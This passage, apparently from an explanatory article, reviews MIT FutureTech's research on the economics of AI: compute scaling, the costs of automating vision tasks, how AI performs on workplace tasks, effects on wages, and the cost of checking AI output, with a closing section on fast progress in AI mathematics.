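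The group has stated safeguards against funder influence for at least one project, the Delphi study. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study, in which the experts rated finance as one of the most vulnerable sectors. Saeri and colleagues write that the bank reviewed the study's design but did not influence how the team gathered, analysed, interpreted or presented its data. The five core researchers declared no competing interests, and the data are public, so others can redo the analysis. A funder that reviews the design can still affect which questions the researchers ask. FutureTech's public description of its funding names the donors but gives no general rule on whether they can review, delay or block a paper.

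## How did the work turn to AI, and what does Thompson say about it now?

Thompson has asked how much of the improvement in chess programs and weather forecasts comes from more calculation. The same question led him to AI. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), he and three colleagues argued that accuracy in deep learning was rising only because compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, was rising far faster. His co-authors were Kristjan Greenewald of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Keeheon Lee of Yonsei University and Gabriel Manso, then at the University of Brasilia.

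They attributed the heavy computation to the flexibility of neural networks. A network isn't told in advance which features of a picture matter, so it has to process a great many. In a simulation with 1,000 possible factors, of which only ten mattered, a simple model built on the right ten needed 15 examples to reach a given accuracy. A model that included all 1,000 needed 1,500 examples, or 175 with a standard technique for ignoring useless factors. That technique greatly reduces the data needed but reduces the calculation much less.

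The formula follows in a few steps. Training cost grows with the number of examples multiplied by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Large networks need more parameters as the examples increase, so the cost grows with the square of the number of examples. Error falls, at best, with the square root of that number. Halving the error therefore takes four times the examples, four times the parameters and 16 times the compute:

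compute ∝ performance⁴

The four researchers went through 1,058 papers and found that the compute needed in practice grew faster than the theoretical minimum. On ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, it rose with about the ninth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error rate. Halving the error would therefore take 2⁹, or 512, times the compute. This estimate is rough, since the exponent could plausibly lie anywhere between 7 and 13.9, which would put the increase between 128 and about 15,000 times.

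They estimated that cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5 to 5 percent would take 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion. That multiple matches an exponent of about 14, which they got from a second measure based on the hardware used. An exponent of nine would give a multiple of about 1,800. Another type of curve fitted the data about as well and implied a far higher cost. They did not expect anyone to spend that much, and concluded that progress would stall unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

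When Thompson returned to Lorica's podcast in October 2026, the host began by proposing that they score the paper. Thompson's later research supports about half of it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the 809 language models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and divided the differences among four causes: training compute, methods available to everyone by a given date, the developer's own methods (the "secret sauce"), and anything specific to one model.

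Among the best-scoring models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. From late 2022 to early 2025, top models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5. A tenfold increase in compute would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

Methods matter much more for smaller models. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even models from the same company differed in efficiency by a factor of about 40. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15 percent fell by a factor of 50.

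Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look. The study calculates compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. If a developer trains a small model on text generated by a larger one, the study doesn't count the larger model's compute. It also leaves out the compute models use while answering, which newer models rely on heavily. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period, so its compute is an estimate.

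The 2020 paper was right that progress depended on scale but wrong about how soon the cost would stop it. Developers found the money and spent it on language models with paying customers rather than on improving ImageNet scores. Mertens and colleagues still expect progress at the frontier to slow if compute can't keep growing at its past rate.

### From what AI can do to what it costs

The next step was to apply the same accounting to firms that use AI. Most forecasts of automation had measured AI exposure, meaning which work tasks AI could perform, whether or not using it would pay. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) also considered cost. They identified 420 tasks in US jobs that depend on looking at something, such as reading a scan or checking parts for damage, and asked people who knew the work how accurate a replacement would have to be. They then estimated what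 a computer vision system of that accuracy would cost to build, maintain and run for five years.

Their example is a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes up about 6 percent of a baker's work, so the most that a camera and software could save is

0.06 × 5 × $48,000 = $14,400 a year.

Over five years, at the study's 5 percent discount rate, that is worth about $65,000. The bakery would have to buy, train and maintain the whole system for less than that, and $65,000 would hardly pay one software engineer for a year. A bread factory with hundreds of people doing the same task could spread the cost over all of them.

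Accuracy is expensive here for much the same reason as in the 2020 paper. In the study's cost formula, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of training examples needed by more than 300. A firm that can tolerate a few spoiled eggs would therefore pay far less than a hospital that can't miss a tumour.

At the costs of the time, the vision tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks. *The last mile problem in AI*, which Thompson wrote with Martin Fleming and Wensu Li and Brookings published, reports that automating 80 percent of the tasks was technically feasible. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) puts the share worth automating at about 11 percent when each firm builds its own system. This figure is probably lower in part because it counts only the part of each task that workers spend looking.

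The 23 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest. It was calculated for firms that pay for a custom system, and a general-purpose language model removes most of that expense. The developer has already paid to train the model, and the customer pays by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Many of these models also accept images, so a baker could have one check a photo of the flour for almost nothing. Someone still has to connect the model to the firm's own records and routines and find out when to trust it, and big firms can spread that cost more easily too.

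### A rising tide at work

FutureTech also asked workers to grade AI's work, since cheap access is worth little if the work is poor. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI improves in "crashing waves", quickly going from useless to excellent at a few tasks, or in a "rising tide", improving at most tasks together. Open Philanthropy and an unnamed technology company funded the study.

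The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. The team first used GPT-4 to remove tasks, mostly physical ones, in which a language model would cut the time needed by less than 10 percent. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of the rest, and 41 models, the newest from August 2025, answered them. The graders had at least six months' experience in the occupation and did not know that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it.

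The results come from 60,845 evaluations, after the team threw out and replaced about 43 percent of the original data for poor quality:

| Standard, with no human edits | Share of answers, all models | Projected success by 2030, best models |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough to use | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

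Success rates varied less between occupations than one might expect, from about 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent for the written side of installation and repair. They also fell only slowly as tasks got longer, by about 6.6 percentage points for a task that takes a person ten times as long. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found a much steeper drop on software and research tasks. At METR's slope, the same tenfold increase would lower a 60 percent success rate to about 34 percent.

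A wave has a steep slope, where a slightly better model suddenly succeeds at tasks of a length that earlier models failed at, while a tide has a shallow one, where a better model improves a little at tasks of all lengths. In MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens compares the gradual change to standing on a beach while the water rises around everyone.

AI models are improving quickly. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from 60 to 70 percent on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Their failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

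The study also reports that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds far more dramatic. The doubling time is this short largely because doubling a task's length lowers success by only about two points, so a gain of two points counts as a doubling. With METR's steeper slope of success against task length, the same progress would give a doubling time of nearly eleven months. Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rates for this reason.

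The shallow slope may be partly due to how the team built the tasks. Each task had to fit into about 150 words, include all the necessary information and need no more than 700 words in reply. In a real 20-hour job, people spend much of the time finding documents, using software and talking to colleagues, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A short written case leaves most of that out. The graders also estimated the task lengths, though their estimates would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap with METR.

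### Which part of the job

Even a good forecast of which tasks AI can do would not be enough to predict what happens to pay. *Expertise*, a 2025 paper Thompson wrote with the MIT labour economist David Autor, found that automation can raise or lower wages depending on which tasks it takes over. Pay falls when a machine takes over the expert part of a job, because more people can do what is left. Pay rises when it takes over the routine part, because the remaining work demands more expertise.

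Thompson gives an example of each in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, a November 2026 Fortune commentary with Damian Saccocio, who coordinates FutureTech's partnerships. Satellite navigation on phones meant that taxi drivers no longer needed to know the streets, and their wages fell. Software took over routine checking from proofreaders, and their wages rose. But higher pay for those who remain doesn't mean that as many people keep their jobs. The rising-tide study can't distinguish between the two cases, because its graders judged tasks one at a time, without asking which ones made the job hard to enter.

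The commentary's main advice is to ask what AI costs, not whether it can do the job. The best models in the rising-tide study produced usable work about two-thirds of the time, so someone has to check for the unusable third. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, checking the AI's version takes 15 minutes, and the employee redoes every failure from scratch. The average time is then 15 minutes plus a third of an hour, or 35 minutes, which saves about 40 percent. If checking takes 40 minutes, using AI saves no time.

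The cost of checking recurs with every task, so a large firm can't spread it the way it spreads the fixed cost of building a vision system. Thompson and Saccocio write that going from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step, and that for most tasks AI is "a collaborator rather than a replacement". They want policymakers to track AI's cost and reliability as well as its abilities.

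### Fast theory, slower work

Thompson expects faster change in theoretical research. He told WIRED that AI would soon transform it, citing the study of theory problems, in which the figure rose from 2 to 35 percent in two years.

The two studies' rates can be compared using the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds multiplied by about five each year on the theory problems and by about 1.4 on the workplace tasks. If the odds on theory problems kept growing at that rate, a success rate of 35 percent would rise to 73 percent in a year, which would look very much like a wave to a theorist. The comparison is rough, and the workplace figures stop in 2025, so they would not show any acceleration since.

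Mathematics has moved faster still. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked these models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025 the models matched the best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On November 20, 2026, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Since the late 1970s, theorists had regarded that conjecture as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem.

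Theory can advance quickly while work changes gradually, and Thompson's stress on checking helps explain why. A computer can easily check a formal proof, so a model can fail a hundred times and still be useful if it succeeds once. Unlike the bakery's ingredients, which have to be checked every morning, a theorem needs proving only once. New theory also takes time to reach the workplace. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results in the 372 papers that OpenAI released in October, though he was confident that some of the ideas would eventually have one.

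People who expect a sudden shift can reasonably reply that AI research is itself partly theory. It consists largely of mathematics, code and experiments that a computer can score. If AI takes over that work, it could improve its own methods without waiting for new chips, and each improvement would speed up the next. A gradual trend measured while humans did most of the research would then be a poor guide to later progress. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, examines this possibility.

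The 809-model study offers evidence for both sides. Most of the improvement at the frontier came from compute, which suggests that better methods alone may not go far. Tillman and Davidson discuss a related obstacle: some of the most important methods help only at large scale, so automated researchers with small budgets for experiments might not find them. But 40-fold differences in efficiency within one company suggest that developers still have a lot to gain from software.

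This matters for the 2030 projections, which Mertens and colleagues call an upper bound because compute, chips and algorithms may all improve more slowly in future. That label is too confident, because it accounts for the reasons progress might slow but not the main reason it might speed up.

Employment could also change suddenly even if AI's abilities change gradually, because many firms may find at about the same time that AI has become cheaper than a person for a given task. Svanberg and colleagues recognised this in 2024, when they estimated how much faster automation would spread if one company sold a vision system to a whole industry, so that a small bakery would no longer need the scale of a factory to automate.

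Governments have several years to prepare, according to the rising-tide study, but competition between developers could shorten that time. Thompson has commented in the Boston Globe and BankInfoSecurity on the race between companies and on action by legislators. He told Lorica in October that FutureTech's work on AI risk had been "a lot in the last week or so".
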